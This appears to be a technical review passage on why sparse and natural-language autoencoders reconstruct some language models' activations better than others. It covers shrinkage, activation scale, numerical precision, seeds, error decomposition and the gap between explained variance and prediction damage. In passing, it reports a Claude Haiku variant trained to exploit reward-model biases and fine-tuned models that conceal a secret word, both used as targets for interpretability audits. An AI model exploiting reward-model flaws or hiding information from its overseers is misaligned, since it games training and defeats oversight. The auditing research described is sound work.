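On Pythia 70M, autoencoders trained with an ordinary magnitude penalty produced reconstructions up to about 25% shorter than the original activations at 22 active features. If the penalty caused all of this shrinkage (s = 0.25), it would lower an FVE of 0.80 to 0.75. The true effect is probably smaller, because a reconstruction that misses part of the activation tends to be shorter than the original even without a penalty.

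Other SAE designs also avoid shrinkage. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to choose the active features and another to set their values, so a penalty on the choice doesn't have to reduce the values. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more than k features and simple ones fewer.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and penalty-based SAEs on eight subject models and compared how many of the 50 most important features reappeared in another training run. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share ranged from 6% with TopK to 97% with a magnitude penalty, while on Gemma 2 9B it ranged only from 63% to 95%. One Gated run on Qwen failed altogether because training diverged, and the Gated result for Pythia 6.9B was sensitive to how they set the sparsity. These results measure reproducibility, not how much FVE differs between the designs,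 but they show that a design can train reliably on one model and poorly on another.

### Why the same settings can fail on another model

The size of a model's activations affects how strong a given penalty is. Suppose a feature should have the value a. The SAE chooses a value z to minimise

(a − z)² + λz

which gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a value of 4 becomes 3 and a value of 1 disappears. In a subject model whose activations are ten times as long, the same two features would have values of 40 and 10, which become 39 and 9. The second SAE has more active features and less shrinkage, and it scores higher only because the penalty is weaker relative to its activations. Keeping the trade-off the same requires making λ ten times as large.

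TopK has no penalty to adjust, but it still needs a learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the gradient's size. Delisle and Tan used a learning rate of 0.0003 for 20,000 steps, so a parameter can move by about 6 in total. This is plenty for an encoder weight, because the encoder's output grows with its input. It may be far too little for the learned offset if one dimension of the activations averages several hundred, unless the offset starts near that average. JumpReLU thresholds have the same problem.

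chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, describes experiments from the interpretability company Goodfire that show how large the effect can be. Storing Adam's running averages in 8-bit numbers made the updates to the JumpReLU thresholds about 13 times smaller. In a short run, this produced an SAE with 331 active features per token, compared with 20 at full precision. Restoring full precision for the thresholds alone brought the number down to 27. The result comes from one random seed, but the training loss gave no warning of the problem. A researcher who checked only FVE might have taken the denser SAE for a better one.

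Dividing all of a model's activations by a constant would make penalties and thresholds comparable across models, but the choice of constant matters. In Goodfire's measurements, activations at the start of a sequence were 55 times as long as ordinary ones in Qwen 2.5 3B and 14 times as long in Gemma 2 2B. If one token in 128 is a sequence start, dividing by the root-mean-square length gives ordinary activations a length of about 0.20 in Qwen and 0.64 in Gemma, so the same penalty is still about three times as strong on Qwen's ordinary tokens. Dividing by the median length avoids this problem.

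Chaudhry and colleagues avoided the scale problem by rescaling every activation to the same length, though their SAEs then didn't have to reconstruct differences in length.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further by giving every direction similar variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, at two dictionary widths and several levels of sparsity. Whitening lowered the average FVE from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs and from 0.813 to 0.772 for SAEs with a magnitude penalty. The comparison for magnitude-penalty SAEs is less controlled, because the same penalty can produce a different number of active features after whitening.

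The features became more useful for some purposes even though reconstruction got worse. The accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose from 0.754 to 0.809 with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may make the SAE use part of its code for directions that are mostly noise.

Sarawatula and Klindt reversed the whitening before computing the training loss, so errors in high-variance directions still counted most, but FVE fell. One likely reason is that whitening changes which features TopK selects. A feature that is unusually strong for a low-variance direction can outrank one that would remove more of the original squared error.

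A drop of about 0.04 is enough to reverse many comparisons between subject models. The effect also depends on the model. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, whitening greatly reduced content error on Qwen 2.5 7B but slightly increased it on Gemma 2 2B.

### The amount of training text

Training for longer can reverse which of two subject models is reconstructed better, as it did for Pythia 70M and 410M. Two recipes with the same number of steps can also differ greatly in how much distinct text they use. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or 82 million in total, but drew them from only 5 million tokens, so the SAE saw each activation about 16 times. It would have had only about five distinct examples of a feature that appears once in a million tokens. This shortage matters more for subject models with many rare features.

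### Numerical precision and random seeds

Goodfire's main experiment tested how much memory researchers could save by storing numbers with fewer bits. It compared 72 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using eleven combinations of number formats and three random seeds. Each SAE had 32,768 features, used BatchTopK with k = 100, and was trained on 500 million tokens.

On ordinary text, storing the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits lowered explained variance only slightly, from 0.815 to 0.806. It changed classification accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), by less than the spread between full-precision runs with different seeds, which was 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen.

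The same SAEs differed widely on sequence-start tokens, which Goodfire had left out of training. With optimiser averages stored in 8 bits or fewer, reconstruction error on Gemma's sequence starts was 23 to 66 times as high as at full precision. In one format, stochastic rounding held the error to 2.1 times the full-precision level and slowed each training step by only 1.6%. This method rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities proportional to how close it is to each value, so small updates are preserved on average instead of always being rounded to zero.

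Plain 8-bit storage multiplied the error on sequence starts by 23.5 for Gemma but only 5.6 for Qwen, although Qwen's sequence-start activations have much larger norms relative to its ordinary ones. Using the same low-precision recipe on both models and testing on all tokens could therefore make Gemma look harder to reconstruct than it is.

More training made this weakness worse. In a separate set of 8-bit runs on Gemma, an SAE had 8 times as much error on sequence starts as on ordinary tokens after training on 114 million tokens, and 147 times as much after 909 million. SAEs with wider dictionaries also did worse on the excluded tokens, relative to ordinary ones, even at full precision.

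How much the seed affects FVE depends on the SAE design. Two identically configured Goodfire SAEs differed by only 0.0001 in explained variance. For Pythia 70M with about 32 active features, Chaudhry and colleagues found that FVE varied by 0.001 across three TopK seeds but ranged from 0.696 to 0.759 across three elastic-net seeds. The elastic-net range is as wide as the gap between Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, so with that design, a single run of each model would have been useless for comparing them.

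### How NLA scores change during training

Reinforcement learning after the warm start roughly doubled the FVE of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. For Gemma 3 27B, it raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

The NLA that ceselder trained on Qwen3.6 27B has a detailed record of scores on held-out text.

| Reinforcement learning steps | FVE |
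|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.680 |
| 40 | 0.694 |
| 80 | 0.712 |
| 160 | 0.734 |
| 320 | 0.755 |
| 590 | 0.775 |

More than half the gain came in the first ten steps. After that, each doubling of the number of steps added about 0.02, which fits the logarithmic trend that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. At that rate, stopping training after 100 steps gives an NLA a score about 0.05 lower than stopping after 600. Scores taken ten steps apart sometimes differ by more than 0.01, so a difference of that size between two final scores means little.

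The number of steps doesn't reliably measure the amount of training, because batch sizes differ. The NLA for Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* was trained for 500 steps with 256 activations per step, or 128,000 in all. ceselder's NLA used 522 per step and passed that total after about 245 steps. ceselder chose the larger batch to reduce noise and because training reached a higher score with it, so two NLAs trained on the same number of activations might still perform differently.

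The summaries for the warm start also vary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 describe four or five features of each text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described two or three in the Qwen3 8B summaries. A fair comparison would use the same texts and summaries for every subject model and recompute only the activations. ceselder did this for Qwen3.6 27B, reusing texts and explanations from a Qwen3 8B dataset.

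Activation scale matters for NLAs too, even though FVE ignores it. Before inserting an activation into the verbaliser's prompt, researchers multiply it by a constant, the injection scale. In the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the inserted vector much longer than a normal token embedding. They suspect this keeps the early layers from altering it much before it reaches layers that can interpret it. They found the verbaliser was sensitive to the scale and chose it separately for each model. Their rule of thumb is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. They didn't retune the scale during reinforcement learning, so a poor initial choice could put one subject model at a disadvantage throughout that stage.

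### Changes to the NLA recipe

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests several changes to the standard recipe. The researchers gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and added a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. They also trained a version that accepts activations averaged over up to 256 tokens.

The paper evaluates these changes mainly by what the descriptions reveal, such as a writer's native language, rather than by FVE. It reports an FVE of about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbaliser receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens, but a reconstructor given only the text of those tokens reached 0.64. Extra input can therefore raise the score without making the subject model's activations easier to describe.

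Another change rewards descriptions for true claims and penalises false ones. Applying this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so the researchers used it only for the last 50 steps, weighted to account for about half of the variation in reward. An NLA trained this way isn't directly comparable to one trained on reconstruction alone, even if both use the same number of steps.

The researchers trained the main variants with three seeds each. Results on one test, which looked for signs that the model knew it had made something up, varied so much between seeds that the researchers didn't use it to compare recipes. FVE may be much more stable, but this variation is a reason not to compare NLAs using a single run of each.

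### Does a stronger model make a better autoencoder?

Changing the subject model normally changes the autoencoder too, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the subject model. In kitft's released collection, the reconstructor has 8 billion parameters for Gemma 3 12B, 19 billion for Gemma 3 27B and 47 billion for Llama 3.3 70B. A larger model may write more precise descriptions and contain more information about the topics they mention.

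Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that this knowledge matters. They trained an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The NLA's own training text contained none of these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. The NLA started from the modified model, so it already contained information about the study, which probably helped it detect the idea in the activations.

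Starting the reconstructor from the subject model has another advantage that doesn't depend on the model's strength. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the subject model's layers, so if it received the exact text the subject model had read, it could compute the original activation almost perfectly. A different model would first have to learn how the subject model represents that text.

Researchers could separate the quality of the autoencoder from the difficulty of the activations by training NLAs built from each of two models on the activations of both. They would need a learned linear map where the activation dimensions differ. The scores below are invented to show how this would work.

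| Activations from | NLA built from the small model | NLA built from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Large model | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The usual comparison, in which each model describes its own activations, would give 0.75 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one. With either NLA held fixed, the large model's activations score 0.10 lower than the small model's. The usual comparison shows only half of this difference because the large model is also the better autoencoder.

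Something similar could be true of Claude Opus 4.6, whose NLA has a lower FVE than the two Haiku models' NLAs. If Opus makes a better autoencoder than Haiku, its activations are even harder to reconstruct than the scores indicate. Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because each NLA would probably have an advantage on its own model. It would help to add a third model, preferably from a different family than either subject model, as a common verbaliser and reconstructor.

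### A matched protocol

A fair comparison requires the same task and the same opportunity to find good settings for each subject model, but the settings don't all have to be identical.

| Part of training | Same for every subject model | Set separately for each |
|---|---|---|
| Text | passages, passage length, rule for excluding tokens | nothing |
| Input scale | method of normalisation | the constant, such as the median activation length |
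| SAE code | sparsity rule, and either k and n or their ratios to d | penalty or threshold strength needed to reach the target L0 |
| SAE optimisation | optimiser, number format, method for reviving dead features | learning rate, weight of the auxiliary loss |
| SAE training length | rule for when to stop | number of tokens needed to meet it |
| NLA warm start | texts, summaries, number of examples | injection scale, learning rate |
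| NLA reinforcement learning | number of activations, descriptions per activation, token limit, rewards | learning rate |

Researchers should give each subject model the same number of tuning runs, because the best of twenty runs will usually score higher than the best of five. They should choose the settings on one set of texts and report scores on another. They should also publish the final L0 and the number of dead features, since either can differ between subject models even when the training recipe is the same.

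For SAEs, a reasonable stopping rule is to keep doubling the number of training tokens until a doubling lowers FVU by less than 0.005. NLAs could take a very long time to meet this rule, since their scores were still rising by about 0.02 per doubling at the end of ceselder's record. Comparing NLAs after the same number of activations is more practical, and plotting the whole curve shows whether one model is catching up with the other.

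Finally, researchers should train autoencoders with at least three seeds at the best settings, then repeat the comparison at slightly higher and lower learning rates. A gap between subject models needs to be clearly larger than the differences caused by changing the seed or learning rate. If Llama 3.2 still scored 0.06 below Gemma 3 in these runs, with scores varying by about 0.001 between seeds, unequal training would be an unlikely explanation.

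## Why are some texts and tokens reconstructed worse than others?

A narrow SAE and a much wider one mostly reconstruct the same tokens worst. Some of the error on these tokens comes from features too rare for the SAE to have learned, and widening the dictionary reduces this part of the error. The rest hardly changes with width, at least in the middle layers of the most closely studied models. A language model's average score therefore depends on how many rare and difficult inputs the test text contains.

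### Wider dictionaries struggle with the same tokens

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) compared SAEs with 16,000 to one million features, all trained to reconstruct layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features per token. The researchers predicted each token's squared error under a wider SAE by multiplying its error under a narrower one by a constant that was the same for all tokens. The predictions were accurate for every pair of widths, though less so when the widths were far apart.

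They could also predict the error from the activation itself. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They fitted a linear formula to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The formula generally accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error. It did worse in the first few layers and much worse in the last few.

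In Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the reconstruction error better than simpler measures such as the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features and the model's prediction loss, except in the first few layers, where token identity worked best. An SAE on an early layer may therefore reconstruct rare words poorly, but in deeper layers the context also matters.

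### How to divide the error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation has two parts:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + D

The yᵢ are feature directions, and the wᵢ are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any one token. D is a dense part, such as noise, that no short list of features could describe. If the SAE has learned only the most common features, its error is

x − x̂ = missing features + D + introduced error

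The introduced error covers mistakes on features that the SAE does have, such as a wrong value or a slightly wrong direction.

Nobody can observe these three terms directly, so the researchers fit a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation x. They call the prediction, Bx, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

Splitting the error into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a remainder might separate missing features from mistakes. Suppose an activation is 3y₁ + 2y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are at right angles, and the dictionary lacks y₂. The error is then 2y₂. A matrix that keeps only the y₂ component of an activation gives the exact error on every token, so the missing feature counts as linear error. The dense part of the activation also counts as linear error if it shares its directions with no features.

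Now suppose the dictionary contains y₁, but the SAE switches it off whenever its strength is below 1. The error along y₁ is 0.5 when the strength is 0.5, and zero when the strength is 3. No fixed multiple of the strength gives both errors, so this mistake is part of the nonlinear error.

Shrinkage could make the two hard to tell apart, because shrinking every feature by the same fraction produces a linear error. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But if B were only correcting for this, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them is only about 0.5.

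Across the SAEs tested, B accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The share was smaller for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. At a fixed sparsity, however, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activations' total variance in the middle layers. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

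with a constant nonlinear FVU of 0.122. The difference between 0.186 and 0.122 is linear error that would remain however wide the dictionary became, which they attribute to the dense part. The table shows what the two fits give at three widths.

| Dictionary width | Missing features | Dense part | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
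| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |

Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes nearly three quarters of the error from missing features but less than a third of the total error. The nonlinear error's share of the total rises from 39% to 56%. In a sample of 100 tokens, the per-token linear error also fell as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. This would explain why wider SAEs still reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

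The nonlinear error stayed constant as the dictionary widened at two middle layers, one in each Gemma model. At four other layers, it fell somewhat, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to be sure. It also fell when more features were active. The values of 0.186 and 0.122 therefore describe one layer at one sparsity, and both assume that trends seen up to a million features continue in larger dictionaries.

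### Does the division work?

Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations with known errors. For these activations they used an SAE's own reconstructions, which are exact sums of dictionary features. They passed the reconstructions through the SAE again after removing some dictionary entries to imitate missing features. They also added noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part had a 0.98 correlation with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a 0.90 correlation with the output noise. Each estimate was only weakly correlated with the other kind of noise (0.10 and 0.14).

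The method failed on a different kind of artificial data, in which each activation was a sum of about 100 directions drawn from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. The researchers imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. Even without noise, the linear map couldn't recover all of the missing part, and it did worst when an intermediate number of directions were missing.

Overlap between the directions probably explains this. A linear map can predict the error perfectly when no directions are missing, because the error is zero, or when all of them are, because the error is the activation itself. When only some are missing, they overlap with those still present, and no single matrix can separate them. If the features in real language models overlap in this way, some of the "nonlinear" error may come from features that the SAE hasn't learned.

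Tests on real errors give some support to the division between linear and nonlinear error. The researchers trained a new SAE on each kind of error from a 16,000-feature SAE. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If linear error consisted mostly of missing features, one might expect a new SAE to explain more than 46% of it.

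Another test is how well the length of the error can be predicted. If features are at right angles and each has a fixed strength, every active feature adds a fixed amount to the error's squared length, so a linear formula can predict the squared length. Across 329 SAEs, the length was clearly harder to predict for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error is less like a sum of separate features than the linear error is.

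A standard encoder picks its features in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good combination of dictionary features for each token. This lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so choosing the wrong features is probably not the main cause of that error. Curved features or slightly wrong dictionary directions could be responsible.

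### Rare inputs and hard inputs

A domain that makes up little of an SAE's training text is at a disadvantage even if its activations are simple. Earlier work at Anthropic, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that the frequency of cities, foods, animals and chemical elements in the text predicts whether an SAE learns features for them. The same presumably applies to whole domains. Suppose that Finnish makes up 1% of the training data and English the rest, and that one feature is active on one in 1,000 Finnish tokens and another on one in 1,000 English tokens. In 100 million training tokens, the Finnish feature would be active about 1,000 times and the English feature about 99,000 times.

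Researchers can test whether an SAE reconstructs some text badly because that text was rare in its training data by training a second SAE on that kind of text. Suppose the first SAE has an FVU of 0.20 on web text and 0.35 on medical text. The second, trained on medical text with the same k, dictionary width and number of tokens, has an FVU of 0.25 on medical text. This closes 0.10 of the 0.15 gap, so about two thirds of the gap came from the training data. The rest may be because medical text is inherently harder to reconstruct.

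This comparison is still slightly unfair, because the medical SAE can devote its whole dictionary to one subject while the original SAE has to cover everything. That makes the original SAE's score on web text too easy to match. A better reference is an SAE trained on an equally narrow part of the web text.

Retraining made a difference for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in earlier research, AI agents investigating why this model misbehaved succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the documents and failed with one whose training text didn't. Their own SAE, trained only on general text, had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model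 bias. An SAE could evidently learn something about this subject from the documents that it didn't learn from general text. But the experiments tested whether the features were useful, not how much of an FVE gap retraining closed.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues retrained NLAs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation for the same token. These differences lack the component that all of a model's activations share, so they are unlike anything in the NLAs' original training data. Each fine-tuned model concealed a secret word. The researchers continued the NLAs' reinforcement learning on differences from six of these models, adding a reward for descriptions that named the word, and tested the NLAs on seven others. The share of descriptions naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

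The gap that remains after retraining is not good evidence that Gemma's activation differences are harder to describe, because the Gemma NLA also had much less varied training data. Its secret-word examples all came from a token before the user's message. A model's activation at that token is the same whatever the user writes, so each fine-tuned model provided only one distinct example.

### Position in the passage

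Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) found that SAEs reconstruct tokens more easily when they come early in a passage. For this reason, Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage. Early tokens are probably easier because their activations have less context to summarise. The first token's activation depends on that token alone at every layer, while a later token's activation can combine information from hundreds of tokens.

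So the length of the test passages can affect the score. Gao and colleagues compared model sizes on passages of 64 tokens, and Delisle and Tan used passages of at most 128 tokens in their main comparison, so neither comparison included any of the later tokens that Engels and colleagues studied.

Later tokens aren't always harder to reconstruct. The released SAE for Pythia 160M had a slightly lower content FVU on Delisle and Tan's long passages than on their short ones. Error may stop rising once a few long-lasting features capture the component that all the tokens of a passage share in deep layers. But even the long passages, at 2,049 tokens, are short compared with the contexts current models accept. An activation near the end of a long document or conversation may hold information that none of these tests cover.

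### First tokens, digits and chat templates

First tokens are an exception to the rule that early tokens are easy. Their massive activations can produce very large errors, especially if the SAE's developers left such tokens out of training. In Qwen3 8B, Cagnetta and Acevedo sometimes found another massive activation later in the passage. In text from The Pile it was usually on a digit, and in Wikipedia text it was on the first content token after a short opening one. Two tests of the same SAE could therefore give different results because one includes more digits, even if the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens equally well in both.

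Chat templates add another kind of unusual token, the fixed markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. An experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues shows how much the information available to an NLA can vary from one of these tokens to the next. They combined activations for three words, as in the analogy "king − man + woman", and checked whether the NLA's description named the expected fourth word.

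When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions did so 80–87% of the time for all four subject models. At the token that gives the speaker's role, they almost never did. At the line break just before the model's reply, the rate was 87% for Llama 3.3 70B but low for the other three models. The four NLAs would therefore look about equally good in a test at the words themselves, but Llama's would look far better than the others in a test at the line break. These rates measure what the descriptions of combined activations contain, which might not match FVE on ordinary activations.

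### Code, other languages and dialogue

Large collections of general text seem to give similar scores, as Cagnetta and Acevedo found with The Pile and Wikipedia articles. However, The Pile is a mixture, so its average score could be good even if one of its smaller parts is reconstructed poorly.

Code and mathematics could be either easier or harder to reconstruct than prose. Their fixed patterns should suit a dictionary of recurring features, but a token's activation may also depend on an exact variable name or quantity from much earlier in the text. The Qwen 2.5 7B NLA failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, but that model had been heavily retrained and the text was also different, so either change could explain the failure. Running one unchanged model on both code and prose would separate the effect of the text from that of retraining.

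For languages other than English, the effect probably depends on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo cite earlier research finding that features shared between languages are most common in the middle layers. An SAE trained mostly on English should therefore transfer best there. It should do worse in early layers, which depend more on the particular tokens, and in the last layers, where the model selects a word in a particular language. If so, a comparison between middle layers would underestimate how poorly the SAE reconstructs other languages in the early and last layers.

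Dialogue differs from web text in content and format, but the Llama Scope SAEs still worked well on chat histories, except at the last layer. The Claude NLAs had much less dialogue in their training text than the open ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can increase the share of chat during reinforcement learning because this stage needs no written summaries. If an NLA trained mostly on web text does badly on chat, researchers could add more chat at this stage to test whether too little chat in training was the cause.

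### What an English description captures best

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVE only for each NLA as a whole, not by text type or token position. Their check of factual claims gives indirect evidence of which information the descriptions preserve. They ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on general text, and another model extracted claims from the descriptions and compared them with the original passages. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about specific details. For example, one description named a particular Korean chronicle, but the passage discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that work.

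Training for low reconstruction error can allow such mistakes. Suppose one detail accounts for 2% of the activations' variance, and the description gets it right with probability p and otherwise names an unrelated alternative at random. The best reconstructor multiplies the detail's usual contribution by p, because the description doesn't indicate which claims are true. This recovers p² of the detail's variance. With p = 0.3, mentioning the detail reduces the error by only 9% of 2%, or 0.18% of the total variance. Getting it right every time would recover the full 2%. A theme that accounts for 20% of the variance affects the error ten times as much, so training favors getting the theme right more strongly.

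Results from real reconstructors roughly match this argument. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Translating the whole description into French lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

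The warm start also favours topic and tone. The prompt for the example summaries suggested features such as genre, style, grammar and the direction of an argument, but not a token's exact position in the passage. The released open NLAs still show this influence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLAs' descriptions typically open with a label for genre and format, even when the researchers were looking for something else.

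A short English description can easily state one important fact precisely, for example that the current token is "rabbit" or that the expected answer is 491. It is harder to describe an activation that holds many exact values at once, such as the strengths of dozens of features or the positions of several earlier words. A short passage would have to spell them out or leave most of them vague.

### How the test text can create a difference between models

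Suppose a test contains several types of text. Type g makes up a fraction p_g of the tokens and has an average squared error of E_g and a variance of V_g around its own mean. The FVU for the whole test is

FVU = Σ p_g E_g / (Σ p_g V_g + B)

where B is the variance between the types' mean activations. The mixture can change the score in two ways.

If one type of text is harder to reconstruct, the overall score depends on its share of the test set. Suppose an NLA has an FVU of 0.20 on web text and 0.40 on chat, and the activations from both types have the same mean and variance. Its overall FVE is 0.79 when 5% of the test set is chat and 0.70 when 50% is.

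Mixing two types of text can raise FVE even if both are equally hard to reconstruct, because the overall mean is a worse guess for each type than that type's own mean. Suppose each type has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.3, so FVE is 0.70 on either alone. If their means are a distance of 1 apart, the variance between types, B, is 0.25 for an even mixture. The error is still 0.3, but FVE rises to 1 − 0.3/1.25, or 0.76. With only 5% chat, FVE is 0.71.

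Even when every model is tested on the same text, the comparison can depend on which text is chosen. In the tests of NLAs on models trained to hide a secret word, the change in FVE after fine-tuning was worse for Llama 3.3 70B than for Gemma 3 27B by 0.12 on neutral prompts and by 0.26 on prompts asking for the secret word. Each set had only ten prompts, none longer than three sentences.

Chat templates can also turn the same conversation into different tokens for different models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that Llama's template inserts a date before the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), while Gemma's has no separate place for a system prompt. In a short conversation, template tokens can make up much of the text used to test reconstruction.

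Researchers can prevent most of these problems by scoring each type of text separately, using its own mean and variance, and then averaging the scores with the same weights for every model. They can also separate early tokens, late tokens and template tokens this way. If one subject model scores higher in every group, the mixture of text can't be the reason for its lead.

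## Does a higher score mean a more faithful reconstruction?

A higher FVE doesn't reliably mean that one language model's reconstructions preserve its predictions better than another's. Across the nine models in Delisle and Tan's comparison, the rank correlation with splice cost is about −0.04 for total FVU and only 0.13 for content FVU. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the nine by total FVU, is only sixth by splice cost. The measures agree better within a single model. Removing PC1 before training lowered both content FVU and splice cost in all nine.

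A high score also leaves open whether an SAE has found the features that the model uses, and whether an NLA's description is true.

### Why errors of the same size do different damage

Squared error treats all directions alike, but a model's predictions are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error, and with a suitable choice of directions, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is approximately

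KL ≈ ½ Σ fᵢeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the error along direction i and fᵢ is how sensitive the predictions are to that direction. The squared error is Σ eᵢ², which gives every direction the same weight.

Suppose a model has two directions, with sensitivities of 0.001 and 0.1. One SAE makes errors of 3 and 1 along them, and another makes errors of 1 and 2. The first has a squared error of 10 and a KL divergence of about 0.05, compared with 5 and about 0.20 for the second. The first SAE therefore has the lower FVE, even though its KL divergence is only about a quarter as large.

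### SAE errors compared with random errors

In early 2024, an interpretability researcher compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The SAE reconstructions raised prediction loss and KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't cause this gap, because shortening the original activation to the length of the reconstruction hardly changed the predictions. A build-up of errors over many tokens wasn't the cause either, since a large gap remained when the researcher replaced only one token's activation. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

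These results suggested that SAEs make unusually harmful errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that much of the gap came from the kind of random error used for comparison. A purely random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model used only 256 of those dimensions, two thirds of a random error's squared length would have no effect. An error of the same length that lay entirely within the 256 dimensions would do about three times the damage.

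Lee and Heimersheim therefore built errors that resemble real variation. They took the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or between two real activations from other tokens, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. The effect of these errors on the predictions was generally much closer to that of the SAE error. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs of several sparsities, but the match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

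SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as errors in the directions that activations normally occupy. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector. The evidence on damage comes only from GPT-2 small, and other models may be sensitive to different directions.

Two further results from Lee and Heimersheim show why FVE can't replace a test of predictions. With standard SAEs, errors of the same length did more damage when the SAE had fewer active features. They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These generally have large squared errors but low KL divergence, so an SAE can score worse on FVE and still preserve the model's behaviour better.

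### High variance explained, damaged predictions

The Pythia experiments in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (February 2026) show how far the two measures can diverge. The table gives the FVE of middle-layer SAEs and the percentage increase in the subject model's prediction loss from splicing in their reconstructions.

| k | Pythia 70M: FVE | Rise in loss | Pythia 160M: FVE | Rise in loss | Pythia 410M: FVE | Rise in loss |
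|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.810 | 63% | 0.907 | 67% | 0.961 | 73% |
| 16 | 0.855 | 42% | 0.924 | 46% | 0.968 | 47% |
| 32 | 0.891 | 27% | 0.938 | 30% | 0.974 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.922 | 16% | 0.951 | 19% | 0.979 | 19% |

Every SAE for Pythia 410M has a higher FVE than every SAE for Pythia 70M. Yet the 410M model's loss rises by 73% with an SAE whose FVE is 0.961, while the 70M model's loss rises by only 16% with one whose FVE is 0.922. Within each model, a higher FVE always goes with a smaller rise in loss, but the same gain in FVE goes with very different changes in loss. In Pythia 410M, the loss increase shrinks from 73% to 19% with an FVE gain of only 0.018, while a similar reduction in Pythia 70M accompanies a gain of 0.112.

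A larger set of runs on the 70M and 410M models covered six values of k from 8 to 256. At the middle layer, the 410M model had a higher FVE and a greater percentage rise in loss at all six values. This pattern appeared only at the middle layer, where one direction holds nearly all the variance in Pythia 410M.

The log includes a warning against reading much into the order of the models. Each setting has one training run, the test covers about 51,000 tokens, and the confidence intervals for the rise in loss overlap at every k in the table. The percentages are also relative to each model's own loss. A larger model usually starts with a lower loss, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage.

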